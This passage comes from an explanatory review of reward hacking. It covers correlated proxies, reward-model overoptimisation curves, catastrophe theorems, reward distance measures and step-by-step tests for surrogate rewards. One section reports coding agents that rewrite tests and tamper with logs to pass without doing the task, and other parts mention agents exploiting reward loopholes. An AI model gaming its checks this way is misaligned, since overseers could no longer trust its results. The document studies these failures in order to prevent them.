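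One author conceded in the discussion that the angle has a related weakness, because it gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that hardly ever occur. Two rewards may therefore be far apart by this measure even if they seem close to people who have watched ordinary behaviour.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a surrogate because it correlates with welfare under some familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. They model that behaviour as a reference policy, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with welfare over the states and actions the policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when maximising such a proxy produces less welfare than the reference policy did.

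Each half of the definition of reward hacking excludes some bad outcomes. If a designer rewards the exact opposite of welfare, the result will be terrible, but this is not reward hacking because the reward never tracked welfare. If maximising a surrogate brings a small improvement where a large one was possible, regret is positive, but this is not reward hacking because welfare still improved.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the surrogate minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy guarantees a minimum improvement in welfare. A short calculation shows how such a guarantee arises. Write φ₀ for the occupancy measure of the reference policy and φ for that of the new one, and measure how far apart they are by the chi-squared divergence,

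χ² = Σ (φ(s, a) − φ₀(s, a))² / φ₀(s, a).

Let c be the correlation between surrogate and welfare under the reference policy. Let Δr and Δu be the changes in the average surrogate and in average welfare, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Regressing the surrogate on welfare in data from the reference policy splits it into c times welfare and a remainder. The remainder averages zero in those data and has variance 1 − c². Under the new policy, its average can differ from zero by at most √((1 − c²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The rest of the rise in the surrogate must come from welfare, so

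Δu ≥ (Δr − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c.

For example, suppose the correlation c is 0.8, so √(1 − c²) is 0.6. A policy with χ² = 0.25 that raises the surrogate by 0.4 must raise welfare by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. A policy that departs further from the original, with χ² = 1, and raises the surrogate by 0.5 is not guaranteed to raise welfare, because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

This resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. If θ is the angle whose cosine is c, then √(1 − c²) is sin θ, and welfare is sure to rise only if the surrogate rises by more than sin θ per unit of distance. Here, however, distance depends on what the reference policy did. If the new policy visits a state that the reference policy never visited, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

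Developers of language models penalise departures from a reference policy, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions rather than occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the important changes. If software redirects complaints to an unread mailbox just once and otherwise behaves as before, its actions have hardly changed, but every later file is different. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training, maximising a correlated surrogate without a penalty produced a lower true reward than the reference policy did. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure gave better results than penalising changes in actions.

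The guarantee depends on c, and estimating c requires at least a sample of cases in which somebody has observed welfare. A designer without such a sample can still use the penalty but has to guess its strength.

### Fitted curves for language models

Experiments on language models provide the most detailed measurements of how welfare changes with the strength of optimisation, although "welfare" in these experiments is a score given by another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model against each surrogate.

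They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the surrogate model and on its training data. The score is highest when log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting level at about 148.

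Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the surrogate score that the model could reach but did not measurably improve the gold score. In this experiment, the penalty therefore offered no benefit over stopping earlier. This result is consistent with the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues, which concerns a different divergence and promises only some improvement over the reference policy.

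The same formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting a known flaw in the surrogate, its sensitivity to answer length, did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

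More recent work asks how the right amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the surrogate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever the method, the expected gain over the original model is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

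where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The first limit can be illustrated by choosing the best of n random responses. This has a KL divergence of a little less than log n, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no information about the others. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the designer should increase K in proportion to log(pM). Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million then doubles the recommended KL divergence, but raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

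Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and surrogates with 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable surrogate, the gain stays within a constant factor of the limit however large K is, even if the comparisons are noisy. In that case welfare levels off without falling. The assumption of normal rewards matters here, as it did in the example of the matching rules.

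### Cheating on the test

A gold model stays fixed while the agent learns, and the agent can influence its score only through the text it writes. Agents that write and run software can sometimes change the test itself. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey behaviour ranging from padding answers to rewriting tests and tampering with logs. They hypothesise that models move towards test-rewriting and tampering as they become more capable, but a survey of separate studies cannot show that one kind of behaviour develops into another.

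Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a system is. Passing a test is a surrogate for doing the task, but an agent that rewrites the test can pass without doing the task.

### What happens with unlimited optimisation

Experiments cover only existing agents, but two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse what would happen if an agent were powerful enough to find the best policy for almost any surrogate reward.

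In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on the final outcome. They compare an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or about welfare with one that understands the world but maximises an arbitrary reward. The first will probably achieve little and do little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The second may rearrange everything in pursuit of its reward. They assume that the second is much worse for people, and call a result catastrophic if welfare falls below some threshold between the levels the two agents produce.

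To stay above the threshold, the surrogate has to carry enough information about welfare. Let v be the threshold, and let w be slightly more than the welfare that comes from maximising an arbitrary reward. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. The number of bits of information must be at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

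The bracket grows with the number of bits it takes to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes are possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer has to list about a million safe ones before the agent can probably reach one.

With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. This is a lot of work but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a program that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured w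 or p for a real system, so we can't tell from the theorem which estimate is closer to the truth.

The result also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the welfare of one outcome from the welfare of any other. This is far from how people judge outcomes, since someone who dislikes a power cut on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The paper leaves three topics to future work: more realistic kinds of generalisation, surrogates that the designer keeps updating, and trained systems that do not explicitly maximise anything.

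In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how close a surrogate must be to welfare before a designer can rule out catastrophe. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states and the designer can limit the share of states in which surrogate and welfare disagree. If no state reaches the top of the welfare scale, a single disagreement can be enough for catastrophe. They give the example of a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings of the switches. An agent may value three of the settings exactly as people do but give the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash.

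In a continuous world, no level of agreement between the surrogate and welfare, short of perfect, is enough to guarantee a good outcome. A surrogate can match welfare everywhere except for a very narrow spike at the worst state, and an agent with unlimited power to optimise will go to that spike.

In a third model, the surrogate rises with every attribute that people value, but may give the attributes the wrong relative weights. An agent that optimises this surrogate never wastes resources, but it can end at any efficient combination of attributes, including the one people like least. A restaurant's software that gives weight to both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The loss of welfare depends on which trade-offs are possible. In Neth's example with two equally important attributes, if neither can fall below zero,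 the worst efficient combination still gives welfare of about 4.25 out of a possible 6.64.

These theorems all concern whether a catastrophic surrogate exists, and Cross and colleagues state that the theorems do not show how likely one is to arise. They add that the function with a spike is not a natural one, and that they expect most surrogates that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing which functions training tends to produce.

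They nonetheless favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantiliser, which they credit to Taylor (2016). A quantiliser ranks a reference policy's actions by the surrogate and picks at random from a top share of them, such as the best 1%. If the reference policy chooses harmful actions one time in 10,000, a quantiliser using the best 1% chooses them at most one time in 100, even if every harmful action ranks near the top. An agent that always took the highest-ranked action might choose a harmful one every time. The quantiliser gives weaker protection when the reference policy already chooses harmful actions often, or when even one rare mistake would be intolerable.

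### When harder search is better

Stronger optimisation often raises welfare. It did so, or at least did no harm, in about four fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, and larger networks caused no drop in four of the nine pairs built by Pan and colleagues. In one of these, the researchers rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score, which a player mostly earns by shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane safely at the start of the level.)

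Weak optimisation can lower welfare. If the employment agency's software maximises the share of time employed but looks only one period ahead, it chooses fast instead of slow, and welfare is 2/3 instead of 5/2. When the surrogate's best policy is also best for welfare, limiting the agent's optimisation only keeps it from reaching that policy.

Staying close to the reference policy has a similar drawback. If the agency has always used the fast option, its records contain nobody in a good match. The slow policy and the unread mailbox are then both infinitely far from the reference policy by the chi-squared measure. A strict penalty excludes both, although the slow policy would nearly quadruple job seekers' welfare and the unread mailbox would harm them.

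Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model, for any amount of information, however small, there is a surrogate carrying that much information and an intermediate degree of optimisation with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. This holds provided that some of the uninformed policies that look equally good are in fact better than others. The designer cannot learn the right degree from the proof. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the designer's reactions. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest alternating between training and collecting more data about the reward, so that the agent stops where the surrogate becomes doubtful and continues once the designer has checked it.

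## How a designer can test a surrogate

A designer can start testing a surrogate before any agent maximises it. The first tests below need only a list and a computer, later ones need people's judgement, and the last are trials on real people. If a surrogate fails an early test, the designer doesn't need to run the later, more expensive ones.

### Step 1: list the components of welfare

The designer writes down everything that welfare consists of, and notes who observes each component and when. For the employment agency, the list might begin like this:

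| Component | Who observes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a job | The agency | The same day |
| Keeping the job | The employer | Months later |
| Whether the job suits the worker | The worker | After a few weeks |
| Loss of skills | Nobody, unless someone tests for it | After years |
| Other job seekers who miss out on the job | Nobody | Never |

Placements cover only the first row. The agency could fill in the second and third rows by telephoning employers and workers, and the fourth by paying for skill tests, but no record will show who else would have got the job.

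Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list eight components of a self-driving car's performance, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They point out that regulators' measures, such as miles per collision, cover only two of the eight. California also makes companies report how far a car drives before a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver takes over more often and so prevents collisions, which makes the car look worse on this measure but better on miles per collision.

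The list can also reveal double counting. For example, a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

This step requires talking with the people affected, but little data. It can reveal components the surrogate leaves out, if somebody thinks of them, but doesn't show how much they matter.

### Step 2: compute the worst-case regret

The designer next writes down a set W of welfare functions that might be the true one. The worst-case regret of the policy that maximises the surrogate is

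max over u in W of [ max over φ of Σ φ(s, a) u(s, a) − Σ φʳ(s, a) u(s, a) ].

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the term "witness" for the reward function at which this maximum occurs. The witness shows the designer which possible reward function makes the surrogate most dangerous.

Suppose the agency knows how long each kind of job lasts but not how much better a good match is than a poor one. Let unemployment be worth 0 per period, a poor match 1 and a good match g. (In the triangle of achievable policies, g instead meant the time spent in good matches.) The fast policy then yields 2/3 per period and the slow policy 5g/6, so the slow policy is better whenever g exceeds 0.8.

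If the agency is sure that g lies between 1 and 3, the regret of the fast policy lies between 1/6 and 11/6. The fast policy is the wrong choice throughout this range, so the agency can reject placements as a surrogate without knowing the exact value of g.

The agency can find the worst case by checking only the two ends of the range. The highest achievable welfare is a maximum of linear functions of g, and the welfare of the fast policy is linear in g, so the regret is convex in g and largest at one end of the range. With several unknown weights, the designer has to check every combination of extremes. Twenty weights give about a million combinations, and each requires solving a decision problem.

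Often no policy is best for every possible welfare function. If g could be as low as 0.5, slow might lose 1/4 per period, but fast could still lose 11/6. A mixture that gives slow a weight of 88% has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.22. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that finding such a policy, called the minimax-regret policy, is intractable in general. A designer who only wants to test one surrogate doesn't need to find one.

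When g may be close to 0.8, a small survey can settle the choice. Suppose the agency asks 100 workers in good matches how their situation compares with being unemployed or in a poor match. If their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.05 and will be within 0.1 of the true g about 95% of the time. An estimate of 0.95 would clearly favour slow. An estimate of 0.82 would leave doubt about which policy is better, but the loss from choosing wrongly would probably be small. The wrong policy loses 5/6 of the distance between g and 0.8 per period, so following an estimate that is within 0.1 of the true g loses at most 1/12 per period.

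The survey must include some workers in good matches. An agency that has only used the fast policy would have to try the slow one on some job seekers first, or survey people who found long-lasting jobs on their own, though they may differ from its clients.

The calculation can go wrong if the set W omits the true welfare function or if the transition probabilities are wrong. In the recession described earlier, the slow option finds a good match with probability 1/10 per period. It then yields g/2, and the fast option is better for any g below 4/3. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) allows for this by taking the worst case over a set of decision problems that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. If g lies between 1 and 3 and a recession is possible, the slow option loses at most 1/6 and the fast option at most 11/6, so the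 agency should still reject placements.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In a large problem, finding the best policy for even one welfare function can take too much computation, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two reward functions without working out any policies.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, then computes the correlation between the resulting rewards across a chosen sample of transitions. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

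EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it can find faults that training an agent would miss. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the surrogate ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on this surrogate goes to A, so the fault doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome for the person.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

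16 K ‖u‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖u‖ is the overall size of welfare, γ is the discount factor, and K is large if the chosen sample seldom includes transitions that the best policies make. Even with three states, three actions and a uniform sample, K could be as high as 27, which makes 16K equal to 432. The distance therefore has to be tiny before the bound is useful. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that an exact calculation needs every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments.

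Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee small regret relative to the range of welfare that policies can achieve. Unlike EPIC, their own family of measures, called STARC, uses the transition probabilities. A STARC measure removes every difference between two rewards that does not affect the ranking of policies, scales the rewards to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. When a designer switches from one policy to another that the surrogate ranks at least as high, the loss of welfare, as a share of the achievable range, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such switch, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. In 49,152 comparisons between randomly generated rewards, the correlation with actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

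The STARC guarantee covers every switch between policies that would raise the surrogate reward, so it is stricter than a designer needs if the agent reaches the surrogate's maximum. The table gives one version of the STARC distance for the agency, using long-run averages and g = 3. Each distance is the sine of half the angle between the surrogate and welfare after both are projected onto the directions in which the polytope extends.

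| Surrogate | STARC distance from welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time employed | 0.33 | 0 |
| Placements + 1.6 × employed share | 0.43 | 0 |
| Placements + 1.4 × employed share | 0.44 | 11/6 |
| Placements | 0.77 | 11/6 |

The distances put the surrogates in a sensible order but, like the angle, do not predict the jump in regret between 0.43 and 0.44. Estimating the distance from samples adds another error. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but they estimated it as 0.90, on a scale where exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart. Their estimates still put this shaped reward and three other rewards in the expected order of distance from the original.

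A more basic difficulty is that these measures require a welfare function to compare the surrogate with, and Gleave and colleagues accept that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer can instead compare the surrogate with the candidates in the set W. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if the rewards share a source of error. For example, ten rewards learned from the same caseworkers' ratings could all leave out the diverted complaints.

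### Step 3: compare whole trajectories

People find it hard to put numbers on welfare, but they can often say which of two trajectories (full records of what happened) went better. The designer can show informed people pairs of trajectories and check whether the surrogate gives a higher total reward to the one they prefer in each pair.

A designer can test the agency's surrogate by comparing two workers over twelve periods. The first goes through four cycles of one period unemployed and two in a poor job. The second waits two periods and then spends ten in a good job. The agency's software receives a reward of 4 for the first worker and 1 for the second. Anyone who would rather be the second worker can see that the surrogate is faulty without modelling the labour market.

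Showing people whole trajectories is important because when they judge a short clip, they also count what they expect to happen next. The surrogate can then reward progress as if it were the goal.

Knox and colleagues tried this test on published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crashing car a higher total. This can happen when a car earns points for progress. Knox's slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describe a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing, so it ends with 3, while the parked car has 0.

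A reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still lead an agent to take too much risk. Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent that maximises this reward sets off. It would stay parked only if more than one trip in six ended in a crash.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine driving rewards. Even under the strictest reward, the break-even crash rate was 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. These rewards come from research papers, one of them about a racing game, so the figures are weak evidence about cars on the road.

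A realistic penalty might teach a car that is still learning never to move. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

Comparing outcomes and comparing risks are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Two more look for definite faults:

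- **Rewards for means.** At least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.
- **Loopholes.** When a trained agent does something undesirable, the designer can edit the record to remove that behaviour and recalculate the total. If the total falls, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

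The remaining four are warning signs: missing components, double counting, design by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people have to do these checks by hand, which is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests that programs that generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the checks.

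### Scoring the comparisons

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If the surrogate and the human judge agree on P pairs, disagree on Q and have no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The driving example compares a successful trip, a parked car, a crash and a trip with a 10% risk of crashing, which make six pairs. A cautious person's ranking would differ from the reward's only on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

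The designer can calculate this score without a welfare function, and potential-based shaping does not change it if the trajectories in each pair start the same way. The judges also do not need to rank many trajectories. In a small grid world, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for that grid world. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task's own performance measure, so the experiment tests how useful the score is when that ranking is correct.

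A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the judgements of one of the researchers, who acted as the expert. In it, 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on rewards from the six who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on rewards from the other five. The standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

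A high score does not guarantee low regret. Suppose people rank ten trajectories, and a surrogate ranks nine of them in the same order but puts the worst one at the top. It orders 36 of the 45 pairs correctly, for a score of 0.6, but an agent that maximises the surrogate picks the worst trajectory. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favours the score over training agents, partly because training is expensive and partly because the score covers all the trajectories, not just those the surrogate ranks highest. But the top-ranked trajectories matter most for a strong optimiser, so the designer should check them separately.

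Comparing trajectories also fails when the judges see too little, as the caseworker did, or when nobody thought to include the trajectory the agent will find. It can also raise false alarms. For example, the employed share ranks some pairs of policies wrongly, but an agent that maximises it still chooses the best policy.

### Step 4: measure welfare on a random sample

To find harm that nobody imagined, the designer has to look at how people fare under the new policy. The agency could visit a random sample of the workers it has placed. It should draw the sample after the placements, so that the software cannot treat those workers differently.

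Visits are expensive, but the surrogate can reduce how many the agency needs. Suppose the agency uses its files to predict every worker's welfare, averages the predictions, and corrects that average by the average error among a random sample of workers it visits. Because the sample is random, this estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variation in welfare, 100 visits give about the same precision as 400 visits would without the predictions.

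Small samples miss rare harms. If 300 visits reveal no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The designer should therefore add cases where undetected harm is likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends inspecting the episodes with the highest reward and writing policies to exploit suspected loopholes. It also warns that the average can improve while the worst 5% of cases get worse.

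Visits cannot reveal harm that takes years to appear. Their findings also depend on what the visitor counts as welfare, so a visitor who never asks about skills will not learn that they are decaying.

### Step 5: compare policies by experiment

Measuring welfare in a sample of people under the new policy shows how they fare, but not whether they would have done better under the old one. To find out, the designer has to assign people to the two policies at random and compare their welfare. A correlation between the surrogate and welfare in old records can't replace this experiment, because the new policy may change whatever produced the correlation.

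The experiment has to run long enough. Suppose everyone starts unemployed, and good and poor matches are both worth 1 per period, so only the length of the job matters. The table shows the average number of periods a person has spent in work.

| Periods since the start | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

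An agency that stopped after four periods would choose fast, although slow is better in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues report a real example. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they watched more than a comparison group. A designer can also use experiments to check the surrogate by comparing its predictions with long-term results.

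Even a long experiment can mislead if one group affects the other. Where good jobs are scarce, job seekers under the slow policy may take jobs that people under the fast policy would otherwise have found on their own. The experiment would then exaggerate the slow policy's benefit. Assigning whole towns to one policy or the other reduces this problem, but a precise answer requires many towns.

### Step 6: repeat the tests as optimisation continues

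A surrogate that passes every test may still fail once the agent searches more widely, as happened when the traffic controllers suddenly learned to stop cars on the slip road. The designer should therefore measure welfare again at regular intervals and whenever the agent becomes more capable or gains new actions. If the surrogate keeps rising while measured welfare stays flat or falls, the designer should stop and investigate.

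Repeated testing can turn the test into another surrogate. Suppose the agency tries 20 versions of its reward and keeps the one that scores highest in a welfare survey, where each score has a standard error of 0.05. If all 20 were equally good, the winner's score would overstate its welfare by about 0.09 on average. A new survey of the winner removes this bias.

Designers commonly work by trial and error. Of 24 reinforcement-learning experts Knox and his colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. Knox reports that a reward that works best with one learning setup can be inferior with another. Knox and colleagues accept revising a reward when the designer has learned something new about what people want by watching the agent, but they object to changing what the reward measures merely because a particular algorithm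 learns more easily from the new version.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the fault that the tests reveal, and each response has a cost.

| What the tests show | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate omits something that people could measure | Add a measure | Collecting the data, and new ways for the agent to exploit it |
| Welfare rises at first but falls under strong optimisation | Weaken the incentive | Giving up some real improvements |
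| Several possible welfare functions favour different policies | Keep them all in the objective | More computation, and interruptions to ask people |
| The agent could damage something important that nobody can measure | Leave the decision to people | Staff time and human error |

A designer can add a measure without discarding the existing reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction from people's preferences. It proves that total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies when people's choices follow a standard statistical model. The correction will still be misleading if people base their judgements on misleading files.

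For software, weakening the incentive means stopping the optimisation early or penalising departures from the reference policy.

Keeping several welfare functions in the objective can give the agent a reason to ask questions. Suppose the agency's software gives equal probability to g = 0.5 and g = 1.5. If it has to choose now, slow is best, with expected welfare of 5/6 per period. If it can first ask which value is correct, it will choose fast when g = 0.5 and slow when g = 1.5, which raises expected welfare by 1/8, to 23/24. Software that treated g as known to be 1 would also choose slow, but would gain nothing by asking.

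In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves that uncertainty about welfare gives an agent an incentive to seek supervision. But he also shows that if the agent's model leaves out something a person cares about, the agent can keep making mistakes indefinitely, however much it learns about the rest.

The designer also has to decide how the agent should handle any remaining uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents to maximise welfare in the worst case across all true rewards with a given correlation to the surrogate. These agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with earlier methods, and about as well on average.

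Maximising worst-case welfare can be too cautious in other cases. If g could be anything from 0.5 to 3, the fast policy guarantees welfare of 2/3 and the slow policy only 5/12, so an agent following this rule chooses fast. But slow could be better by 11/6 and is never worse by more than 1/4. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this mistake but is harder to compute.

Leaving decisions to people can be worthwhile even if they are often wrong. Suppose g is 3 and caseworkers choose the slow policy for four out of five job seekers, picked roughly at random, and the fast policy for the rest. Average regret is then about 0.37 per period, far below the 11/6 from software that maximises placements. But the caseworkers would still do worse than software that maximises the employed share, which produces no regret.
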